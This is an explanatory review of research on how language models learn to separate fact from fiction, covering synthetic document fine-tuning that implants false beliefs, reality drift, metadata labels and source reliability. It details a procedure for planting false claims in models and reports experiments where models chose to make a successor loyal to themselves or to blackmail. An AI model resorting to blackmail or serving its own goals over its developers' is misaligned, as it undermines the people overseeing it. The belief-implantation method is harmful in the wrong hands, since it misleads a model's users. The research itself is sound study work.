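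The researchers also had each copy write fifty sentences. The Wikipedia copy wrote about election dates, chart positions and ice hockey fixtures. About half of the other copy's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters thought or did. So roughly three-quarters of its output read like a novel, though novels made up only a quarter of its training words. Fifty sentences are too few to estimate the share precisely.

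This fits the idea that a model learns different ways of writing and the points of view that go with them. But Roland and So never asked either copy whether a statement was fact or fiction, so their experiment doesn't show that learning the style of novels helps a model avoid treating their contents as fact.

### Conventions that nobody labels

Nearly all the fictional material in these tests consists of named things or facts from well-known stories, such as Hogwarts, Bikini Bottom and Frodo's journey, but many depiction conventions have no name. In hospital dramas, for example, doctors use a defibrillator to restart a heart that has flatlined, which real defibrillators don't do. Asking "Is it real or fictional?" doesn't help here, because defibrillators and flat lines both exist, and only the effect of one on the other is invented. Similarly, Vikings and horned helmets both existed, but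 the idea that Vikings wore them is invented.

A model is also much less likely to have read a correction. The script of a hospital drama doesn't include a note that the treatment is wrong, and a medical textbook can describe the right treatment without mentioning television. The model would have to detect that the two kinds of text disagree and work out which is more reliable. Familiarity, which seemed to protect models in the study by Dies and colleagues, could make matters worse. People know Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon, but many know the horned helmet simply as what Vikings wore.

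*TruthfulQA* (2021) came closer to testing this. Its categories include fiction, myths and fairytales, and misconceptions, and it counts an answer as false if it presents something from a story as a fact about the world, as GPT-3 did with Asimov's laws. But many of its questions concern well-known errors that people have corrected in print, so a newer model could answer them correctly because it has read the corrections, without having learned anything general about how stories differ from the world.

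## What does a model learn from training documents marked as false or fictional?

Some texts are labeled as fiction or satire, such as a novel with "a novel" on its title page, or a satirical website, which usually has a disclaimer somewhere. If a model took such labels into account during training, it would already have some source awareness. Researchers can test this by writing documents that all make the same false claim, marking them as false, training a model on them, and then asking the model about the claim.

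### How researchers implant a claim

Experiments on this question generally use synthetic document fine-tuning, which means further training on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this five-step procedure to implant 24 false claims in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

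1. The researchers start from several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with reasons and consequences. For a claim about share prices, this background included an invented discoverer, Dr Elena Marconi, and invented brain scans from Stanford.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then thinks up specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. The result is 40,000 documents of some 400 words each.
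3. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and add 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. A program trains a finished chat model to predict the next word of all this text, as in pretraining. It skips the tag when it adjusts the weights, so the model reads the tag but doesn't learn to write it.
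5. The researchers question the model without the tag.

The claims differed in plausibility. Egregious ones, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge. Subtle ones were technical errors that sound right, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were invented news, set before or after the model's training data ended.

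### How deep the belief goes

Researchers in this field say a model believes a claim if it answers and reasons as if the claim were true, across many kinds of question. Repeating "450°F" when asked about cakes isn't enough. Slocum and colleagues therefore set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. They asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. The trained models used most of the implanted claims in such tasks.

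The models also kept most of their beliefs when the researchers told them that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against them for four turns. The only beliefs they gave up were some of the egregious claims. The results could also be inconsistent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

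Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims and trained probes specifically to separate true claims from false ones, including the implanted claims. These probes still picked out most of the implanted falsehoods. They failed on the most plausible ones, namely all the invented news from after the model's training data and three of the five items from before it. Where the probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than the model's disbelief. For instance, the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

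### The same claim in a prompt

Slocum and colleagues compared training a model on a false claim with telling it the claim in a prompt. They had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the one that worked best. The prompted model used the claim in practical tasks, much as the trained model did, but often abandoned it when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger found a further difference in Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. Using a tool that translates activations into words, they also found that "false", "wrong" and similar words came up more often while the model was processing such a fact. A model can evidently connect a claim to its source while both are in context.

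Training can remove that habit. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a prompt before each document. They then put new false facts in the prompt and asked simple questions. The original model acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The words for falsehood also largely disappeared from the activations.

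### Documents that admit they are false

The prompt experiments suggest that a label might help if the model reads it together with the claim. To test this, Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a one-sentence warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of the invented background and specified which parts were untrue. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but made little or no difference to the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

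When shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the model easily spotted the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. But during training, it either didn't use this ability or used it and absorbed the claim anyway.

The training task probably explains this. A document that opens with a disclaimer still goes on to discuss baking cakes at 450°F, and the model has to predict those words. It could do so by learning that cakes bake at 450°F, or by learning that the claim appears in documents with this disclaimer. Every document about the claim has the disclaimer, and the added web pages seldom discuss the subject, so both lessons reduce prediction error equally. If the claim is egregiously false, however, the first lesson conflicts with much of what the model has already learned, which may be why the disclaimers had some effect on such claims.

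Psychologists found that students, unlike the model, benefited when a warning identified the specific error in a film. The students also had an accurate text to remember, whereas the model's new documents all agreed with each other.

The source of the claim also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model believed the claim about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests. But the documents never contradicted each other, so the model never had to choose between a good source and a bad one.

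A label did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents and began each one with an instruction that the following facts were false but that the model must pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers, even for plausible claims. The same instruction worked less well in front of documents, where it prevented belief in the egregious claims but only reduced it for the others. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

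*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives this idea some support. It trained Llama-3.3-70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, using 300 questions and answers for each. The model took on the characters almost perfectly, yet the probe's score for false beliefs of the character's era rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is its average for false statements and 1 its average for true ones. When challenged, the model defended such a belief 14% of the time, though a more intensive form of character training raised that rate to 62%. The 300 examples are also few compared with 40,000 documents. Role-play may therefore protect a model's beliefs only up to a point.

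A novel is more like the documents with disclaimers than like the conversations. It may be labeled as fiction on the cover, but it has no instruction to play a part, and it continues for hundreds of pages as if everything in it had happened.

### Learning the facts or learning the wording

A model can reduce its error on a document by memorising the wording, without learning anything it could use elsewhere. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for studying the difference between memorising a document's wording and learning its facts. OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 100 events, avoiding science fiction and fantasy, and wrote a structured fact sheet about each. It then turned each fact sheet into documents in five styles: news article, social media feed, encyclopedia entry, corporate document and blog post. The documents read like ordinary web pages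 and aren't labelled as fictional, so the experiment shows how models learn invented facts but not how a label would affect that learning.

GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents. To exclude questions answerable from general knowledge, the researchers had it try each one without the document, and used only those it couldn't answer in their multiple-choice tests. They trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% web text. With 50% or 100% invented documents, the models seemed to memorise the wording without first going through a stage in which they also got better at predicting unseen related documents.

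The researchers tested for memorised wording by giving a model the start of a document and checking whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly. They tested factual learning with the multiple-choice questions. Models trained on the documents but not the questions got better at answering the questions, and larger models improved more.

Surprisingly, training on the fact sheets improved the models' answers less than training on the varied documents did, even though the sheets list every fact plainly and the models learned to predict them almost without error. There were far fewer sheets than documents, so the models saw each sheet more often, and this repetition may account for some of the difference.

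Slocum and colleagues got a similar result with the number of documents fixed at 40,000. Making the documents more varied hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions about a claim, but the model used the claim much more in indirect tasks. Models also see depiction conventions in varied documents. The horned helmet, for instance, appears in many kinds of record, which should help a model learn it thoroughly.

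Kirchenbauer and colleagues also kept some events out of training. Scores rose almost as much on questions about these events as on questions about the others, apparently because the models had learned what GPT-4o's inventions tend to be like and could guess better. The researchers conclude that they can't cleanly separate learned facts from learned style. The same problem could affect any study of implanted beliefs, because a model may choose the "right" false answer partly because it sounds like the documents. Researchers could measure how much of the score comes from style by asking about similar claims that the model never saw.

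### When Harry Potter begins to look real

Nutter and colleagues found that synthetic documents can change what a model treats as real in general, beyond the claim in the documents. They call this reality drift and measure it as a loss of reality separation on the real-or-fictional test.

The training documents described AI systems with a hidden habit, such as promoting themselves or raising animal welfare unprompted, and mentioned people and organisations that don't exist. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each of four habits, then asked the copies whether things unrelated to the documents were real or fictional. After training, the probability Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and the probability for the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* rose from 3% to 53%.

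The table gives the average separation in percentage points, where 100 would be perfect. The last column is for a remedy called grafting.

| Model and comparison | Before | After training on the documents | With grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, real and made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, real and famous fiction | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, real and made-up | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
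| Llama-3.3-70B, real and famous fiction | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |

The 55% for Harry Potter comes from comparing the probabilities of a few possible answers, so it doesn't mean that the model would tell a user over half the time that he exists. Linear probes also showed less separation between real and made-up things in Qwen3-14B, with the gap falling from 30.0 points to 9.7. This was mainly because the probes' scores for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while those for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. Both measures indicate that the model distinguishes the two less well, but the answer probabilities suggest that it has become more credulous, and the probes suggest that it has become more doubtful.

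Nutter and colleagues suspected that the damage came from the order of training. Researchers usually add the synthetic documents to a finished chat model, where they may disturb what the model learned in post-training. Ideally they would add the documents before post-training, but repeating post-training is expensive. Grafting is an attempt to get nearly the same result for less money.

Let θ be the model's weights after pretraining and *P* the change that post-training makes to them, so that the finished chat model is θ + *P*. The researchers train the earlier model, θ, on the documents and record how its weights change. If that change is Δ, the grafted model is

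θ + *P* + Δ.

Suppose one weight is 2.0 after pretraining and 2.5 after post-training. If training the pretrained model on the documents lowers it by 0.1, the grafted model uses 2.4. The method relies on the two changes being largely independent, so that adding them works about as well as making one after the other.

An experiment with OLMo-3-32B, whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training, supports the explanation. The researchers trained these checkpoints on the documents and added each resulting change to the final model. The change learned before any post-training reduced the separation only slightly, from 72.1 to 69.5. Changes learned after the first stage of post-training or later reduced it to between 41.8 and 48.7.

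Grafting implanted belief in the documents' invented companies and people as strongly as ordinary training did, but it often produced a weaker AI habit. On a 100-point scale for showing the habit, Llama scored 74.6 with ordinary training and 42.5 with grafting. Qwen's scores were closer, at 60.9 and 53.6.

A much simpler measure was to put a tag in front of every document, as Slocum and colleagues did. In an ordinarily trained Qwen3-14B, this lowered the average probability the model assigned to famous fictional things being real from 51.7% to 25.7%, and to made-up things being real from 58.8% to 27.7%. In the grafted model, these averages fell from 29.9% to 16.0% and from 23.2% to 9.7%. The tag again weakened the habit, by 12.8 points with ordinary training and 9.6 with grafting.

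The tag has no meaning and doesn't mark anything as false. It probably helps because the model can associate the documents' peculiarities with the tag instead of changing its answers everywhere. But it doesn't confine the claims to tagged documents. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag in their main experiments, and their models still believed the claims without it.

Sutradhar and Roger's results support the same conclusion. Using the real-or-fictional test on Qwen3-8B, they found that training on documents about one false fact damaged the separation. Their model trained on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by a statement of its fact, kept most of it. Some of those documents were about true facts, so the model couldn't simply learn that whatever followed such a statement was false.

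### Would ordinary pretraining do the same?

In these experiments, a model is trained on thousands of documents that all make the same claim, usually after the rest of its training and with almost nothing to contradict them. Pretraining documents are more varied. A review of a Viking film may come between an excavation report and a recipe, and the model is trained on all of them before it becomes a chatbot.

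Reality drift seems to depend on this difference. Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the documents mixed with an equal amount of educational web text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. The finished model gave the people and companies in the documents a 94–95% chance of being real, compared with 53% for a model trained on web text without the documents. Yet it rated unrelated made-up things as only 5 percentage points more likely to be real than the comparison model did. So there is little reason to think that pretraining on novels makes a model mistake fictional characters for real people. There is more reason to worry about the claims in the documents, since the model still treated the invented companies as real after post-training. Commercial developers' post-training is far more extensive, however, and might correct some of this.

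Drift also varies with the documents' subject. When the researchers implanted five false claims instead of the AI habits, the separation in Qwen3-14B fell from 87.3 to 67.4, a much smaller drop than with the habits. With grafting, it fell only to 80.5.

These studies did not test disclaimers in ordinary pretraining, where they might well work better. A model that has learned from labelled joke recipes that cakes bake at 450°F will predict real cookbooks badly, so to predict both well it must learn that the joke recipes differ. Models' weaker belief in egregious claims fits this explanation, because pretraining documents contradict those claims most. But many depiction conventions, such as the defibrillator that restarts a flatlined heart, are rarely contradicted.

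Researchers could settle this with an experiment about an invented people that no existing document mentions. They would train small models from scratch on ordinary text, novels that give these people feathered helmets, and excavation reports that give them plain ones. They would vary whether the novels are labelled, the number of reports, and whether the novels appear throughout training or at the end. The most informative question would be about a second invented people, who also wear feathered helmets but appear only in labelled novels. If a model's answers treated their helmets as doubtful, it would have learned something about novels in general, not just the correct answer for the first people.

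### Stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to study another depiction convention, the AI that deceives people or turns against them. This convention is unusual because a model could make it come true. A chatbot learns from text what an AI is like, and its developers then have it act as one. If most of the training text about AI shows it behaving badly, the chatbot may predict that it will behave badly too.

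The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which together made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film summaries.

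They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had written synthetic documents for the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources, but not for the rest, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

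| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| More documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| More documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, and it carried over to scenarios that none of them described. The evidence that stories of bad AI make a model worse is weaker. Random guessing would give 50%, so neither 45% nor 51% shows much of a preference, and the extra bad examples made no difference to the other scenarios. Removing the AI documents lowered the rate, but those documents included factual articles as well as fiction, so the drop can't be attributed to the stories.

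The effects partly survived post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on more text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on more text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

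Nutter and colleagues tested a larger model, with 120 billion weights, trained on documents describing good values for an AI. They used a scenario in which an AI can resort to blackmail. Before post-training, the model never or almost never did so, compared with 19% for a version trained without the documents. After post-training, the rates were 32.5% with the documents and 45% without them, so the documents still helped, but much of their benefit was lost.

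Tice and colleagues had only enough computing power for one training run of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Their models were also small, and were tested on choosing between two described actions, which is very different from taking one. Their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

They also tried fiction by itself. One collection rewrote public-domain novels to include a kindly AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a loyal AI companion. Another contained 28,872 stories about a well-behaved character with an invented name. Both improved the models' choices far less than the synthetic documents, most of which resembled short, dense articles on how AI systems behave. The researchers point out that those documents were much closer to the test scenarios, and that many of the words in long stories go to plot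 and setting. When the model trained on the second collection was told in its prompt that it was the character in the stories, it made bad choices less often than the ordinary model. But its training data also left out the other AI documents, and removing those lowers the rate even without the stories.

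## Can a model be trained to weigh a document by its source?

The disclaimers on false documents had little effect, but nothing else in training showed that those documents were wrong. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) supplied such evidence in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a model on data showing that one source was usually right and another usually wrong, then gave it new statements from both sources with no evidence of whether they were true.

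### Learning which tag to trust

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with an alias, a random string of letters. Some training examples were definitions linking an alias to a name, and others were questions and answers that used only the alias. A definition never appeared next to the questions it would help answer, so the model had to connect them across documents.

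Each definition began with a tag of six random characters that stood for its source. For example, "qwerty" might mark the reliable source and "mfkqzt" the unreliable one.

| Stage | Definition | What the questions and answers show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | xyz was a queen, which fits Cleopatra |
| 1 | mfkqzt abc Socrates | abc lived in the UK, which doesn't fit Socrates |
| 2 | qwerty bgn Darwin | (no questions) |
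| 2 | mfkqzt qwe Curie | (no questions) |

In the first stage, a model that accepts that xyz is Cleopatra will be better at predicting when xyz was born and where she lived, but accepting that abc is Socrates will make it answer questions about abc incorrectly. The model therefore does better if it uses the "qwerty" definitions and ignores the others.

The second stage contained only definitions, all about new people. The model learned to predict definitions with the reliable tag and the unreliable tag equally well, and nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating either kind as more true. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those with the reliable tag and was more likely to give a wrong answer, such as "king", for those with the unreliable tag. If it had absorbed both definitions in the table, it would have answered "scientist" for both bgn and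 qwe.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned something about how to learn without training designed for that purpose. They describe the differences as "small but significant" and show them as curves averaged over 20 runs, not as percentages. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model was less accurate overall, but its accuracy differed more between the two tags.

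### What the effect depends on

The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about one billion weights. The researchers expected this, because a model can only recognize that the source is unreliable if it already knows that Socrates did not live in the UK. Likewise, a model would need some independent knowledge of a subject, such as the Vikings, to notice that films get it wrong.

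The tags also had to predict reliability. The model ignored them when each was right half the time, and relied on them more as they became more predictive. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. The source's reputation outweighed the evidence about the particular definition. A model could learn the occasional mistakes of a usually reliable encyclopedia in the same way, such as the *Britannica*'s horned Vikings.

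In the second stage, some of the definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, although an unknown source might be expected to fall between a good one and a bad one. The researchers are unsure why the new tag did better. When they trained on the data from both stages together, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The two-stage experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to discount a bad source than that it learns to give extra weight to a good one.

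The effect isn't limited to language models that have already been trained on a lot of text. A tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed it weakly. So did an image classifier trained on grids of handwritten digits, where the tag was a row of black and white squares at the top of the picture. All the data were artificial, however, and the researchers say an important next step is to test the effect on the kind of text that real models learn from.

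### How could ordinary training produce this?

One proposed mechanism concerns gradients. The gradient of a training example is the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly affect the model's error on it. If the gradients of a definition and of the related questions point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. Their alignment can be measured by cosine similarity,

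cos(**g**, **h**) = **g** · **h** / (|**g**| |**h**|),

which is 1 when the two gradients **g** and **h** point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Training in the first stage may move the weights to a region where "qwerty" definitions and their questions are more closely aligned, since that alignment helps there and the equivalent for "mfkqzt" does harm.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the predicted closer alignment for the reliable tag before the model had seen any second-stage definitions. The effect also weakened, as predicted, when each training step averaged over more examples. But the model's answers got worse overall too, so this second test is weak evidence.

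The other proposal is that the model stores definitions from the two sources slightly differently and learns to retrieve only the useful ones. To test this, the researchers applied linear probes to the model's activations as it read a question. When the definitions were in their usual order of tag, alias and name, the probes could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried. So the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. It seems to have learned less from the bad source during training, and may be unable to explain why it gives a claim less weight.

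*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the finding as a kind of inference. A source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains why some answers agree with its definitions and others don't, and the model behaves as if it had inferred it. This description fits the finding, but it doesn't explain how the weights come to reflect the hypothesis.

In another experiment relevant to disclaimers, the researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags, so that the model could rely on its knowledge of English. The model linked an alias with a name more strongly after "is", but "is" gave no advantage over "is not" on questions about the person's attributes, such as their country. Apparently a model doesn't get the full benefit of a plain negation during training either.

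Whichever mechanism is correct, the model measures reliability by agreement with the rest of its training text, so here too it can treat a widespread error as true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings might gain credibility this way.

### Preferences without any label

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. When the information came from two sources, the models learned to favour the more reliable one. The paper showed this only for recalling a description, not for the harder task of acting on it, such as replying in German.

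Models also have preferences that nobody deliberately trained into them. In the experiment in *Formality is Favored* (2024), documents in ten styles contradicted each other about the same facts, and models tended to adopt the version written in the style of a textbook, newspaper, scientific report or Wikipedia article. Slocum and colleagues could not have detected such a preference because their documents never disagreed.

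Preferring formal prose would help a model discount many conventions of depiction, since few novels read like scientific reports. The preference would fail when a formal reference work repeats a convention, or when an accurate account is written casually.

### Putting the source in front of the text

A developer can also state the source outright. Metadata conditioning means training with a label in front of each document that gives its source, type or quality. If M is the label and x the document, ordinary training fits p(x), and metadata conditioning fits

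p(x | M) = p(x₁ | M) · p(x₂ | M, x₁) · p(x₃ | M, x₁, x₂) · …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the document's tokens. A label might be "en.wikipedia.org" or "Book, English, history".

If the program treats label and document as one long text, the total error it tries to reduce is

−log p(M) − log p(x | M).

The first term is the error in predicting the label itself. Developers often mask this term, which means the label stays in the model's input but the model is not trained to predict it. The developer already knows the label, and masking directs all of the training towards using it.

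*Steerable by Design* (2026) sets out what the label changes. Without one, a model has to infer the source *s* from the text so far, and its prediction is an average:

p(next word | text) = Σₛ p(next word | text, *s*) p(*s* | text).

Suppose a passage about a Viking has a 70% chance of coming from a novel and a 30% chance of coming from an excavation report. If "horned" is the next word 10% of the time in such novels and never in the reports, a model that isn't told the source should give the word a probability of 7%. A few more sentences of dialogue might raise the chance of a novel to 95%, which would raise the probability of "horned" to 9.5%. If the passage is labelled "excavation report", the probability should be zero however the passage reads.

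This is the pooled mixture from the Viking pictures, with the shares adjusted to fit the text. As with the pictures, a label separates the sources but doesn't indicate which one the model should believe.

### From control codes to Step 3.5 Flash

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues presented in 2019. They put a "control code", such as the source domain, in front of each training document, so that users could choose what sort of text the model wrote by putting a code in the prompt.

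Khalifa and colleagues introduced source-aware training in 2024. They placed an identifier after each document so that the model could later name the documents its knowledge came from. Placing the identifier after the text teaches the model to recognise a source from its text, p(M | x), whereas a label in front teaches it what to expect from a known source. Source awareness needs both abilities, because most of what a model reads in use has no label.

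Gao and colleagues began each ordinary web document with the name of its website for the first 90% of training. They left out these labels for the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. A conventional model scored 55.7 with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Without the cooldown, a model trained on labelled text scored only 50.3 when tested without labels.

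The label also affected the answers when it appeared in a prompt. On CommonsenseQA, the test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7 with no label, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Even a made-up address, factquizmaster.com, improved its score on a similar test. The model had evidently learned that some sites are more likely than others to have correct answers.

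During training, however, the labels didn't have to mean anything. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, always the same one for the same site, the average was again 56.7. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from grouping documents together. This fits with the work of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who also used random tags, so their model could learn only from what the documents with each tag had in common.

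Developers of large models have since adopted the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes StepFun's model with 196 billion weights, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each document has a readable label giving its content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also had to predict the label. StepFun then stopped counting errors in those predictions, assuming the model had learned to use labels.

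StepFun lists code, book, paper and web as examples of content types. "Book" covers both a Viking romance and a monograph on Viking graves, though the domain or the source might separate them. StepFun doesn't report a comparison with a version of the model trained without the labels, so outsiders can't tell what the labels contributed.

### Which labels help, and when

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several labels by training models with 1.5 billion weights and measuring how much text each model needed to match a conventional one trained on 100 billion tokens.

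| Label in front of the document | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Full web address | 60 billion |
| Detailed quality score | 60 billion |
| Detailed topic and format, in free wording | 80 billion |
| Quality score with three levels | no noticeable gain |
| Topic and format, from 24 options each | no noticeable gain |

Only detailed labels sped up training, and combining the web address with the quality score gave no lasting benefit over using just one of them. Some of the gain may have little to do with sources, because adding five new tokens with no information about the document raised the average test score from 46.7 to 47.1. Adding the web address raised it to 47.7.

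On this evidence, a "fiction" or "non-fiction" label, which is coarser than any in the table, would probably not speed up training. It might still help control what kind of answer the model gives. Fan and colleagues cite their earlier finding that topic and format labels control a model's writing better than web addresses do, even though the labels don't make it learn faster.

They also tried putting labels after the document and training the model to predict them. With this placement, three-level quality scores and detailed topics and formats matched the conventional model with 80 billion tokens. The three-level score had not helped when placed before the document. A model seems to learn something from predicting the label that it doesn't learn from being given it.

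Telling a model the source carries a related danger. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of symbols generated by 32 artificial grammars. Each grammar was defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules, and a label could reveal none, one, three or all five of the choices. Half of the training strings had labels, and the rest had blanks in their place. The models then had to complete new strings without labels. The table shows how often the completed strings were grammatical.

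| Choices revealed in training | Given 5 symbols | Given 10 | Given 25 | Given 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With a long enough opening, the models trained on partial labels did slightly better than the one trained without any, but the models trained on fuller labels failed almost completely when the opening was only five symbols. After a short opening, linear probes found hardly any information in these models' activations about which grammar was in use. This suggests that the models became worse at working out the grammar from little evidence because they could read it off the label in half of their training.

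Artificial grammars are much simpler than natural language, and Gao and colleagues' cooldown might repair some of this damage. But people often ask chatbots short questions, and a single sentence quoted from a novel contains few clues to its source. Labelling all the fiction in a training set could therefore make a model worse at recognising unlabelled fiction.

### Does a claim stay behind its label?

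Even if a model learns what a label means, claims in the labelled documents may leak into its other answers. Slocum and colleagues put a meaningless tag in front of documents containing false claims, and the claims still leaked. Sutradhar and Roger found that the leakage depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

Their tags stated the false claim, and the document after each tag presupposed it. They tried learning rates of 0.00006, 0.00012 and 0.00024. When the tag was present, all three rates produced the same level of belief in the claim within 64 steps. When it was absent, belief stayed at the untrained model's level with the lowest rate, but the two higher rates still made the model believe the claim.

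A low rate alone did not prevent leakage. In a separate comparison using only documents, leakage was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the lowest rate, and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones. For their main model, Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary conversations, many with no tag or an irrelevant one, to train the model to keep answering as it had before. These and other chat examples made up less than 6% of the training set.

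After training, the resulting model's reality separation fell from 0.992 to 0.985 for famous fiction and from 0.938 to 0.842 for invented things. Models trained in the usual way on a single false claim, with no tag, averaged 0.925 for famous fiction and 0.620 for invented things.

This is the most encouraging evidence that a model can learn from false documents without taking them as fact. But a tag that states the claim makes the task easier than a "fiction" label would, because the model can read the claim in the tag each time and has less need to store it in its weights. A novel's label doesn't list its contents, so to answer questions about the story, a model must store both what happened in it and the fact that it was a story.

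### The missing test

There doesn't seem to be a published study that labels stories as fiction during pretraining and then checks whether their contents turn up in factual answers. Most studies of labels measure how quickly a model learns or how well it does on general tests, and the studies of reliable sources measure how well a model recalls facts about aliases. The closest result is probably from Slocum and colleagues, whose model did not adopt false claims from conversations that began with an instruction to pretend.

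Gao and colleagues included TruthfulQA among their ten tests, and the labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. This is weak evidence for source awareness because they trained each model only once, a conventional model trained on 50% more text reached 37.8, and the labels named websites but didn't mark text as fact or fiction.

Much of the material for a direct test already exists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' dataset of invented events includes 1,500 documents and matching questions. Researchers could label the documents about some events as fiction and those about others as news. They could then use the design of *MAPLE* (2026), which labels news articles by website, country and continent. It separately varies whether a model has the labels during training and whether it has them when answering questions.

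The trained model would have to be tested on more than real-world facts, because a model that ignored everything labelled as fiction would get a perfect score on those. It would also have to answer correctly when asked what happens in a story, and to retain the story's background facts that are true in the real world, such as that seawater is cold. The hardest questions would be about a depiction convention that appears in labelled novels and also in a few unlabelled web pages. To answer them correctly, the model would have to trust those pages less because of what it had learned about novels, and no label tested so far has been shown to make a model do that.

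## Do models take the type of source into account when they read?

In May 2024 Google added AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to its US search results. According to Fortune (2024), one summary shown to a reporter included the claim that "eating the right rocks can be good for you". Another recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to hold the cheese on. BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reported that some of these answers seemed to come from the satirical site The Onion and from comments on the forum Reddit.

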